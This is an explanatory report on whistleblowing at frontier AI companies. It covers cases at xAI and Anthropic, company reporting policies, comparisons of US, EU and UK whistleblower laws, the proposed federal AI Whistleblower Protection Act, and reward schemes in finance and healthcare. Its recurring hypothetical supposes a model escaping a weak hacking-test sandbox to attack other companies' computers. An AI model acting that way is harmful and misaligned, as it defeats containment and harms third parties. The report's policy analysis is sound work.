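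Kim accuses his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, of ignoring Musk's instructions on safety testing. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, he also alleges that Ba misrepresented figures to avoid an audit required by European rules and told him that "AI will kill us all anyway". Ba dismissed Kim in mid-September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders. Kim wants compensation, punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke California's whistleblower law.

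Neither company had commented when the suit became public, and Ba had left xAI that February for the University of Toronto. Press coverage since June seems to have reported no ruling or settlement, so Kim's claims remain allegations. LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* reproduces the opening of an October 2025 post in which Kim said September had been his last month at xAI and praised the systems his team had built. The company's lawyers may well quote the post, but a polite farewell is weak evidence that someone left willingly, because people looking for work have good reason to be polite.

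### A resignation without an accusation

Coxon's case is different because he resigned and did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing. The 27-year-old pretraining researcher had left OpenAI earlier in 2026 and joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He thought its safety efforts were sincere, but concluded that no company could responsibly develop AI beyond human abilities without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners.

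Coxon was harsher in public, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that he was leaving the industry altogether (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

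Anthropic seems to tolerate public talk of catastrophe, since a manager could write this under his own name. But its chief executive issues similar warnings, so the exchange doesn't show how the company would treat an employee who revealed that it had broken its own safety rules. Coxon lost money because of an ordinary vesting schedule, and a ban on retaliation would not have reduced his loss. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which made the loss easier to bear and gave him a financial interest in the success of one of the companies he was criticising.

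### Where they went next

AIWI followed the careers of the seven people who put their names to the 2024 letter. Most of them did well:

| Signatory | Position in 2024 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Had just left OpenAI | Runs the AI Futures Project |
| Jacob Hilton | Had left OpenAI | Runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit |
| William Saunders | Had left OpenAI in February | Works at Anthropic |
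| Daniel Ziegler | Had left OpenAI in 2021 | Works at Anthropic |
| Carroll Wainwright | Left OpenAI in June | Works at an undisclosed organisation |
| Ramana Kumar | Had left Google DeepMind | Leads an open-source software verification project |
| Neel Nanda | Worked at Google DeepMind | Still there, leading a research team |

Saunders also testified before the US Senate in September 2024 that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. Speaking out evidently doesn't bar researchers from every frontier developer, since Anthropic employs two of the signatories and Google DeepMind kept a third. None of the six who had left is known to have returned to the company they criticised. Of those who left later, Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in June 2026, and Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund. A safety researcher who left Anthropic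 earlier in 2026, warning that the world was in peril, turned to poetry.

Researchers probably lose more by leaving than these careers suggest. People with scarce skills, savings and influential friends can most easily speak publicly, and publicity then helps them find work. The letter's six anonymous signatories, four of whom were still at OpenAI, presumably thought it too risky to give their names. The table also omits former staff who accepted a lifelong silence and employees who looked at the exit papers and decided to stay. Ziegler had left three years before the letter, so his success is little evidence of what people lose by resigning in protest.

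The known cases can also overstate the losses, because disputes attract journalists, while a researcher who raises a concern and gets it fixed rarely makes the news. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within months, according to Fortune (2024). A handful of them became well known. A fair estimate of what researchers lose by leaving would need to compare the whole group's pay, shares and later employment with those of similar colleagues who stayed.

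### What employers now promise

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. It replaced the three-page original with a thirteen-page version in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. The policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, such as breaches of the company's safety framework or gaps in testing. Senior leaders and subject experts review these reports. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and send an update within 30 days. In retaliation cases, it also promises to check on the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

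AIWI found that the new policy wholly or partly met eight of the thirteen recommendations it had made about the old one, but serious gaps remain. The policy has no binding language that would let employees enforce its ban on retaliation beyond what the law already requires, and at-will contracts usually leave management free to dismiss them. The policy also offers no way to appeal. If an employee later sues, the company could withhold records of its investigation under attorney–client privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers secret.

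Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, but it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Anthropic had not published its policies for other misconduct. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that staff can report anonymously through an outside service, and that reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy or, if they concern that executive, to the company's president. Anthropic promises to monitor the system and have outsiders review it, which AIWI says no other frontier developer had publicly done. But Anthropic also writes the scaling policy, so it can narrow what employees may report under this policy by loosening its own rules.

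The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed developers about their policies before either of these publications came out. Some of the developers' answers appear below.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers safety concerns that break no law or company policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protects reports to outsiders | Broadly | Broadly | Broadly | To regulators only |
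| Uses clauses that may limit public disclosure of AI risks | Yes | No | Yes | No answer |
| Specifies remedies such as compensation or reinstatement | No | No | No | No |

These are the companies' own descriptions, and some look generous. The question about outsiders covered regulators, journalists and civil society groups, and OpenAI claimed the broadest level of protection but supported the claim only with a sentence about government agencies. The last row matters most to someone deciding whether to speak. Three of the four companies specified how they would punish a manager who retaliates, but none specified what it would do for the victim.

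The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer the whistleblowing questions. By January 2026 Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI had still not published full whistleblowing policies. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did openly support a 2025 California law that contains such protections.

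Employees have some reason to hesitate before using even a well-designed internal channel. AIWI cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme showing that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. Internal reporters would make up most of these cases anyway, because 75% of the programme's successful whistleblowers in 2021 had also reported internally first. The gap between the two figures suggests that internal reporting carries some additional risk, but how much is unclear because the figures describe different groups of people.

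### Lawyers, grants and anonymous advice

Independent help is most useful before an employee reports anything or signs an exit agreement. AIWI recommends consulting a whistleblower lawyer first to learn which laws apply and how to document a concern without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Its Contact Hub connects insiders with specialised nonprofits and lawyers who work for free, and its Defense Grants offer financial support. The nonprofit Psst.org supports whistleblowers across the technology industry. In 2024 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the signatories of the Right to Warn letter for free.

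Some researchers need a technical opinion more than a legal one. An engineer who sees an odd test result may not know whether it is dangerous, and colleagues who could judge it may report to the same manager. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders help choose independent experts and ask them questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. This protects the employee but limits how specific the question, and therefore the answer, can be.

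Advisers disagree about where insiders should report concerns. AIWI works with companies to improve their internal channels. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, generally advises insiders to avoid those channels, especially where the legal department handles complaints, because company lawyers must act in the company's interest. An AI company that AIWI has not named sent it a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

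Free legal advice and small grants can remove much of the cost of a dispute, but no support organisation has offered to sponsor a researcher's visa or replace several million dollars in shares.

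## Which warnings about AI does the law protect today?

In the United States, whether the law protects an AI researcher who reports a danger often depends on whether the employer has broken a law. No general federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has protected one group at a time, such as airline staff, nuclear workers and employees of listed companies, and has passed no whistleblower law written for AI. Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, so their laws leave out many warnings about AI.

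Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen it and told a government body. A more detailed version of their example makes the laws easier to compare. An engineer at a large frontier developer maintains the closed environment where the company tests its models' hacking skills. She finds a weakness and concludes that a new model may use it to escape and attack other companies' computers. Her manager listens to her concerns but decides to run the test anyway. She writes to a government agency, and a week later the company dismisses her. Nobody has been harmed yet, and as far as she knows the company has broken no statute.

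### California

Most American frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where two laws could apply to a whistleblower. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower section, quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing risk. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk".

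That phrase covers only the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm from the Hugging Face break-in fell far below both figures, so the engineer would need good grounds to fear something much worse.

Whether she is protected also depends on her job and on which agency she tells. Someone who maintains a test environment probably counts as managing risk, but a pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not. The whistleblower section covers reports to the attorney general, but not to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. If she qualifies, she only has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order it to stop retaliating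 and to pay her legal fees.

California's older whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects every employee in the state. It covers reports to any government or law enforcement agency, even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which is important for safety researchers. The remedies include damages and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. But the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation, and the engineer has no such belief.

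SB 53 can change that answer indirectly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and Kodama and Chen explain that its commitments are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the engineer's company had promised in its framework to test hacking skills only in a secure environment, ignoring a known security hole would arguably violate state law, and the older statute would protect her report. Employees therefore get more legal protection when their company makes precise safety promises, which gives companies an awkward incentive to keep those promises vague.

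SB 53 also requires these larger developers to let risk staff report anonymously inside the company and to send them monthly updates on the investigation.

### New York and Illinois

Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states. Section 740 of its Labor Law, expanded in 2022, protects current and former employees and many independent contractors. They may report a practice that they reasonably believe violates the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The report can go to a supervisor or to a public body, including an agency, court or legislature.

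An employee must usually try in good faith to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public and a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence. Courts can order reinstatement, lost pay and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously.

Illinois offers protection similar to New York's. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who tell a superior or a government agency about conduct by their employer that they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Remedies include reinstatement, back pay with interest and further damages of up to $10,000.

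The law would probably protect the engineer in either state, since she has told her manager and can describe a specific weakness in a test. The main doubt is whether her warning concerns "health or safety", because a model that steals passwords from a software company does commercial damage but doesn't necessarily endanger anyone. Her case would be stronger if the escaped model could plausibly reach a hospital or an electricity network.

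New York's RAISE Act will impose duties similar to SB 53's on frontier developers from January 2027. Section 740 also covers violations of law, so employees in New York will be able to report breaches of those duties without having to show any danger.

### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who learn through their work of breaches in listed areas of EU law. It covers contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to Kodama and Chen, the protection covers employees whose contracts fall under EU law, so it would not protect most researchers in San Francisco.

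Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They can report inside the company or to an authority, and the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has an online tool for such reports. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. If the employer then acts against them, it has to prove that it had other reasons. Each member state sets the detailed remedies, which must include a way to obtain temporary relief before the case ends.

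The Directive covers only reports of breaches, but it defines a breach broadly enough to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule and breaches that are very likely but haven't happened yet. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of them. An engineer in Paris could argue that a company breaches this duty when it runs a hacking test in an environment it knows to be weak. The company could reply that the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. No court seems to have settled the point.

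The Code of Practice goes further than the Directive. Its signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person has reasonable grounds to believe is true, even if it reveals no breach of the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code, but Meta declined. The companies make this promise to the European Commission, however, and it gives a dismissed employee no obvious right to sue.

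### The United Kingdom

Many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London, where the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report dangers as well as crimes. The Act also covers agency staff and some contractors. Workers must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm, including that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". Employment tribunals can award uncapped compensation. They can also order a company to take the worker back, though they rarely do.

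The conditions become stricter the further outside the workplace a worker takes the information. A worker who tells the employer needs little more than the reasonable belief described above. To tell an official body on the government's list, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that body's remit. A worker who tells anyone else, including a newspaper, must meet further conditions about motive and reasonableness.

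The engineer would have trouble deciding whom to warn, because Britain has no single AI regulator. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has the right expertise but is a research body, not a regulator. The Health and Safety Executive is on the list and handles dangers that work poses to the public, but it has little experience with software that escapes human control.

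The word "likely" could also weaken her case. In a 2003 case about a related part of the law, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read it as "probable", not merely possible. She believes that the model may escape, but if she put the chance at 10%, her employer could argue that she never believed anyone was likely to be endangered. AI safety researchers often worry about dangers like this, which are improbable in any one test but very serious if they occur.

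### Trade secrets and federal contractors

An employee who is protected from dismissal may still fear a lawsuit over the documents she copied. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 removes some of that risk by giving people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Companies that do not mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements cannot claim certain damages from the employee.

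The immunity has the same central gap, because it requires a suspected violation. An engineer who suspects no violation gets no immunity for sending the agency a confidential diagram of the test environment or, on a strict reading, for showing it to her own lawyer. The immunity also doesn't stop a company from dismissing her, and it doesn't cover disclosures to the press.

Another federal statute protects employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to Congress, an inspector general, certain other officials or their own managers. Several frontier developers sell to the US government, so their staff may qualify. A company would probably argue that the danger must relate to the federal contract, and an internal test of an unreleased model may have no connection to it.

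### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would create one national rule for employers of any size, covering their current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, members of Congress, and people inside the company with authority over the whistleblower or the problem, but not reports to journalists.

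The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. It also protects reports of an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. In either case, the whistleblower must reasonably believe what they report.

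Federal civil servants have had protection under the same standard for decades, so courts have some experience with it. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job in 2004 after telling a newspaper that staff shortages were endangering the public. In her appeals, the court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. She won reinstatement in 2011. The engineer's warning meets these criteria fairly well, since she can name the weakness, the date of the test and the systems within reach. A researcher who warns that superintelligence could kill everyone within a decade describes a far graver harm but would struggle to show that the danger is specific.

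Sayidali and colleagues present the bill as protecting people who disclose such dangers. The text is narrower because it defines the violation as the failure to respond to the danger. The engineer meets this condition because her manager knew about the weakness and went ahead. Someone who tells an agency about a problem before the company has had any chance to react may not meet it. Even the first internal warning might fall outside the definition on a strict reading, though a court could find that a company had already failed to respond by starting a test without proper containment. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

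Dismissed employees would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Those who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into arbitration first.

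The Legal 500 highlights the bill's six-year time limit, compared with three years for civil servants. But that limit applies to lawsuits, and an employee can sue only after complaining to the Department of Labor. The bill borrows the procedure for those complaints from an aviation law, which normally gives employees 90 days to file. Unless Congress clarifies the deadline, an employee who relied on the six-year limit could miss the 90-day one and lose the right to sue.

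### The engineer's chances under each law

The table assumes that the engineer works in the relevant place and has told only her manager and a suitable agency. The answers are interpretations of the legal texts, and courts could disagree.

| Law | Is she protected? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if she fears a catastrophe | Good grounds to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
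| California, section 1102.5 | No | Would change if the test broke the company's published safety framework |
| New York, section 740 | Probably | A danger to health or safety, not only to property |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Probably | The same, with a good-faith belief |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Possibly | Grounds to think the test breaches the AI Act's duty to manage systemic risk |
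| EU Code of Practice | By promise only | Whether her employer signed, and whether the Commission acts |
| UK, 1998 Act | Possibly | Whether harm to someone was likely, and whether she chose the right body |
| US federal contractor law | Possibly | Whether her employer is a contractor, and perhaps a link to the contract |
| US trade secret immunity | No | Would require a suspected violation of law |
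| Proposed federal Act | Probably, if it passes | Whether the company failed to respond appropriately |

She is most likely to work in California, where her protection is weakest. If she moved from her company's San Francisco office to its New York office, she could send the same letter with much less risk.

### Progress in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. U.S. Senate records show that it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support.

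The bill's sponsors then tried two shortcuts. On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, filed nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it among more than 200 amendments filed that day, each of which the Senate "ordered to lie on the table". This means the amendments are available for later debate and have not been rejected.

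The debate did not take place. The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to the watchdog group POGO, but the Senate's 50 to 46 vote to take up its version fell short of the number needed. Negotiators from the two chambers could therefore work from the Senate committee's text, which predates the amendment, though they can still add provisions to the final bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to include restrictions on chip exports, which shows that the bill remained open to new AI measures. The bill's future was also uncertain after the midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

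In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a long debate but fails if a single senator objects. The bill did not pass. If Congress takes no further action before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Its bipartisan sponsorship may help it there, but did not secure a vote in the outgoing Congress.

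In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a separate 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo two independent audits a year and report serious incidents. The draft also contained whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's version stronger.

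Its authors later split the draft into smaller bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven had passed the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Saxena's summary of that bill lists public disclosures, risk plans, incident reports and outside reviews. It does not mention whistleblowers, but a short news report may have left them out.

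The FRONTIER Act could weaken the protection some employees have now. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would not have overridden laws of general application, so section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would presumably survive. SB 53's whistleblower section might not. If the safety frameworks also stopped being binding under state law, California employees would have fewer violations to report. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

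### What should count as a protected warning?

The companies' objection about trade secrets is partly right, because a useful report about a dangerous model might well describe how the company trained it. Supporters of the federal bill can answer that it protects reports to officials and managers, not to rivals or newspapers, and that federal officials commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authority. But the bill also protects reports to members of Congress, whom the Constitution shields from lawsuits over what they say in debate. A senator could read a secret training method into the public record, and the company could not sue over it. Congress could reduce that risk by sending technical details to a small number of trained staff.

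Security raises a harder problem, because a precise account of how a model could escape might also help someone who wanted it to escape. The federal bill treats security lapses as a reason to report, since a company that hides poor security leaves its models open to theft by criminals or foreign governments. But it protects reports to any regulatory or law enforcement agency, including those that can't receive them securely. The engineer could create a new danger by lawfully reporting to one of these agencies. A single designated channel, like the AI Office's tool in Europe, would address much of this problem.

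Mistaken alarms are the hardest issue, because experts disagree about which AI dangers are real. A company might fear that any employee who dislikes a product could call it dangerous, or that a poor performer could file a report to make dismissal harder. The second fear has some basis, because once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, SB 53 and the federal bill both require the company to meet a demanding standard of proof.

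A reasonable-belief standard deals with part of the problem, because it would not protect the engineer if she had merely guessed. A protected report also doesn't oblige the agency to stop the test, or even to agree with her. In the short term, a false alarm therefore takes up some of the investigators' time and causes the company some embarrassment. Far more harm could follow if people are too afraid to give a warning, although agencies would learn to ignore good warnings if false alarms were frequent.

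The existing laws set three different thresholds for protecting a warning. California requires a potential catastrophe, New York a substantial and specific danger, and Britain a likely danger to even one person. California's threshold keeps out trivial complaints, but under it an employee must estimate the number of deaths from an event that has never happened and risk her job on the estimate. New York's is easier to apply because she only has to know what could go wrong and why. The strongest argument for a higher threshold is that AI companies deliberately run many risky tests to discover what their models can do, and if every test counted as a danger, employees could report almost anything. Requiring that a danger be specific and focusing on the company's response, as the federal bill does, seems a better way to address this than requiring a minimum number of potential deaths.

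### Gaps in the bills

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal proposals but argue that these do not yet address all the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. They compare AI with finance, where regulators eventually acted against the contracts that companies used to buy silence.

Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows a large gap in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, cited restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as the reason for the bill. The bill would forbid retaliation against people who report, but Kokotajlo put his shares at risk by refusing to promise silence, not by reporting a danger to an agency. A company could still offer departing staff money or shares in exchange for never criticising it, as long as they remained free to talk to the government.

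The federal bill would also not protect employees who criticise their companies publicly, which the signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter wanted to be able to do. European and British law do allow for public disclosure in serious cases. Coxon's resignation statement would fall outside the bill both because it was public and because he did not accuse Anthropic of any particular failure.

The remedies also suit ordinary employees better than people who are paid mainly in shares. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year and wins her case eighteen months after her dismissal. Double back pay would give her $1.2 million before interest. If she had also lost $2.5 million in unvested shares, this would fall well short of her losses unless the court treated the shares as lost pay or awarded them as damages. Reinstatement would let the shares start vesting again, but she would have to return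 to the company that dismissed her. A foreign researcher might have had to leave the country long before then, because the bill does not extend visas while a case is pending.

Finally, the bill has no procedure for dealing with the danger the engineer reported. The Department of Labor would investigate whether the company had punished her for her report, but no agency would be required to examine the test environment before the test began.

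## How well have whistleblower laws worked in other industries?

A whistleblower law can help expose wrongdoing and still do little for the person who reported it. In American finance and healthcare, which have the longest record, cash rewards seem to bring more fraud to light, but very few employees have won a ruling under the bans on retaliation.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) tried to identify who first exposed each large corporate fraud in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped cases that looked weak, such as those that settled for less than $3 million. For each of the remaining 216 alleged frauds, they searched some 800 news articles to find out who had exposed it first.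 In the case of the energy company Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the whistleblower.

Some companies revealed their own frauds, usually after a crisis or a change of management. Of the other 152 cases, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5% and the SEC about 7%. Journalists' share rose to almost a quarter when the researchers gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

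Employees often learn about a fraud through their ordinary work, but reporting it can badly damage their careers. Of the 27 employee whistleblowers in a sample studied by Dyck and colleagues, between 37% and 45% hid their identity (the paper gives both figures). Among those whose names became public, 82% said that their employers had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed accounting fraud at Xerox, said that his client would never work in corporate America again. The sample is small, and Dyck and colleagues point out that people who expected even worse treatment probably kept quiet.

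In 2002, after the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud. Auditors exposed 24% of frauds after the 2002 reforms, up from 6%, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the new protection affected employees. Their data end in 2004 and so cover only the protection's first two years.

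### How a cash reward works

Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf. The Justice Department investigates and may take over the case. If the government recovers money, the whistleblower usually receives 15% to 30% of it. For example, a billing clerk who sues a hospital chain for overcharging the government could receive $1.5 million to $3 million from a $10 million settlement.

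The Act matters most in industries that sell heavily to the government, and Dyck and colleagues used this to test whether money encourages whistleblowing. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap was about as large after the researchers controlled for whether an industry was regulated and how many layers of management it had. Three of the whistleblowers had already received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, although such cases could take as long as ten years.

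The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because it depends on only 27 employees and healthcare may differ in other ways. Nurses and doctors, for instance, might speak up for the sake of their patients.

Rewards may also prevent fraud. Claims data from 1999 to 2016 for Medicare, the government health insurance for older Americans, suggest that the largest successful whistleblower cases deterred a great deal of later fraud without harming patients' health. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College, who studied companies subject to state versions of the Act and also found that reward laws can deter fraud. Deterrence would be especially valuable in AI, where a company that expects staff to report a skipped safety test has a reason to run the test.

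### The SEC's reward programme

Congress created a different kind of reward in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. Whistleblowers send the SEC a tip instead of filing a lawsuit. If the tip leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The table combines figures from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and from *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, an analysis by the law firm Carlton Fields.

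| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips from two prolific individuals | About 14,000 | About 12,000 |
| Tips from everyone else | About 11,000 | About 15,000 |
| Total awards | Over $255 million | Over $60 million |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |

Tips from ordinary users of the SEC's whistleblower programme rose by about a third in 2025, while the total paid fell by three-quarters. The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) links the figures in the annual report to a slowdown in enforcement at the SEC, which lost 17% of its staff that year. A single large case can also distort a year's total, so the fall doesn't prove that the programme is in decline.

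Very few tips lead to a payment, so someone deciding whether to give up a career would be unwise to count on one. The SEC gave awards to 48 people in 2025. Most of them had reported years earlier, but comparing their number with a year's 15,000 tips suggests odds of a few in a thousand. The SEC also refused awards to 275 people in 2025, often because its staff had never used their information or had already asked them for it.

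### Why percentages suit AI badly

A percentage reward depends on a fine, and a good safety warning may prevent the harm that would have led to one. If an engineer reports a weak test environment and the company repairs it before any model escapes, there is no victim to compensate and probably no penalty to share. In a similar case in 2025, the SEC granted an award to someone who had saved its staff considerable time, but it paid nothing because it had not collected any money.

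Existing AI fines would also produce small rewards. California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower paid the SEC's top rate of 30% would receive at most $300,000 for a single violation. To replace $2.5 million in unvested shares at that rate, the whistleblower would need a case that brought in more than $8 million.

Existing reward programmes could still cover some misconduct at AI companies. An insider with evidence that a developer had lied to investors about a safety test could report it to the SEC, an option that became more relevant at Anthropic when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The False Claims Act might apply if a company sold the government a model under false assurances. Neither would reward a researcher for reporting a grave danger that the company had described honestly.

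Lawmakers could instead pay a fixed sum for each important warning. The SEC pays its awards from a fund that holds penalties from earlier cases, and a levy on frontier developers could finance a similar fund. But a panel would have to decide how much a warning is worth when the disaster it describes has not happened.

### Do rewards do more harm than good?

Companies worry that rewards tempt employees to bypass internal channels. A manager can often fix a problem within a day, but an employee who hopes for a share of a large fine may not tell her about it. The SEC's rules encourage internal reporting, which is optional but can raise an award. More than 75% of people who received awards in 2021 for tips about their current or former employer had either reported internally or understood that supervisors or compliance staff already knew. The 2025 report gives no newer figure, and the 2021 figure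 excludes outsiders and employees whose tips earned no award.

Researchers at Harvard Business School used court records, a professional networking site and background checks to track what happened to whistleblowers. According to Constantine Cannon's *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says*, they found no evidence that rewards lead employees to skip internal channels or make baseless claims. Constantine Cannon is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Dyck and colleagues likewise found that weak shareholder lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere, but this is only an indirect measure of whether whistleblowers there make things up.

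The number of baseless reports probably depends on how hard it is to file one. A lawsuit takes time and legal work, which discourages people with poor evidence, but a tip is free, and two people sent the SEC 12,000 of them in a year. An AI programme built on tips would need staff who could sort them quickly, or a rule like the SEC's that lets it ban people who repeatedly submit frivolous claims for awards.

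Rewards can also encourage delay, because a fraud that grows for another year may lead to a larger fine and so a larger award. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay. Late reports would be more dangerous in AI, because a fine cannot undo the theft of a model. A cap on awards would weaken the temptation to wait, and a fixed payment to the first person who reports a problem would give people a reason to report quickly.

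British authorities have disagreed about rewards. In 2014 the two main financial regulators advised against them, saying there was no evidence that they increased the number or quality of reports. In November 2025 the tax authority introduced an American-style scheme that offers informants 15% to 30% of the extra tax it collects in large cases.

### How employees fare when they complain

Sarbanes-Oxley seemed to give employees a strong position, and one campaigner called it "the promised land". As under California's SB 53 today, employees only had to show that their report had contributed to their dismissal, and the employer then had to meet a demanding standard of proof.

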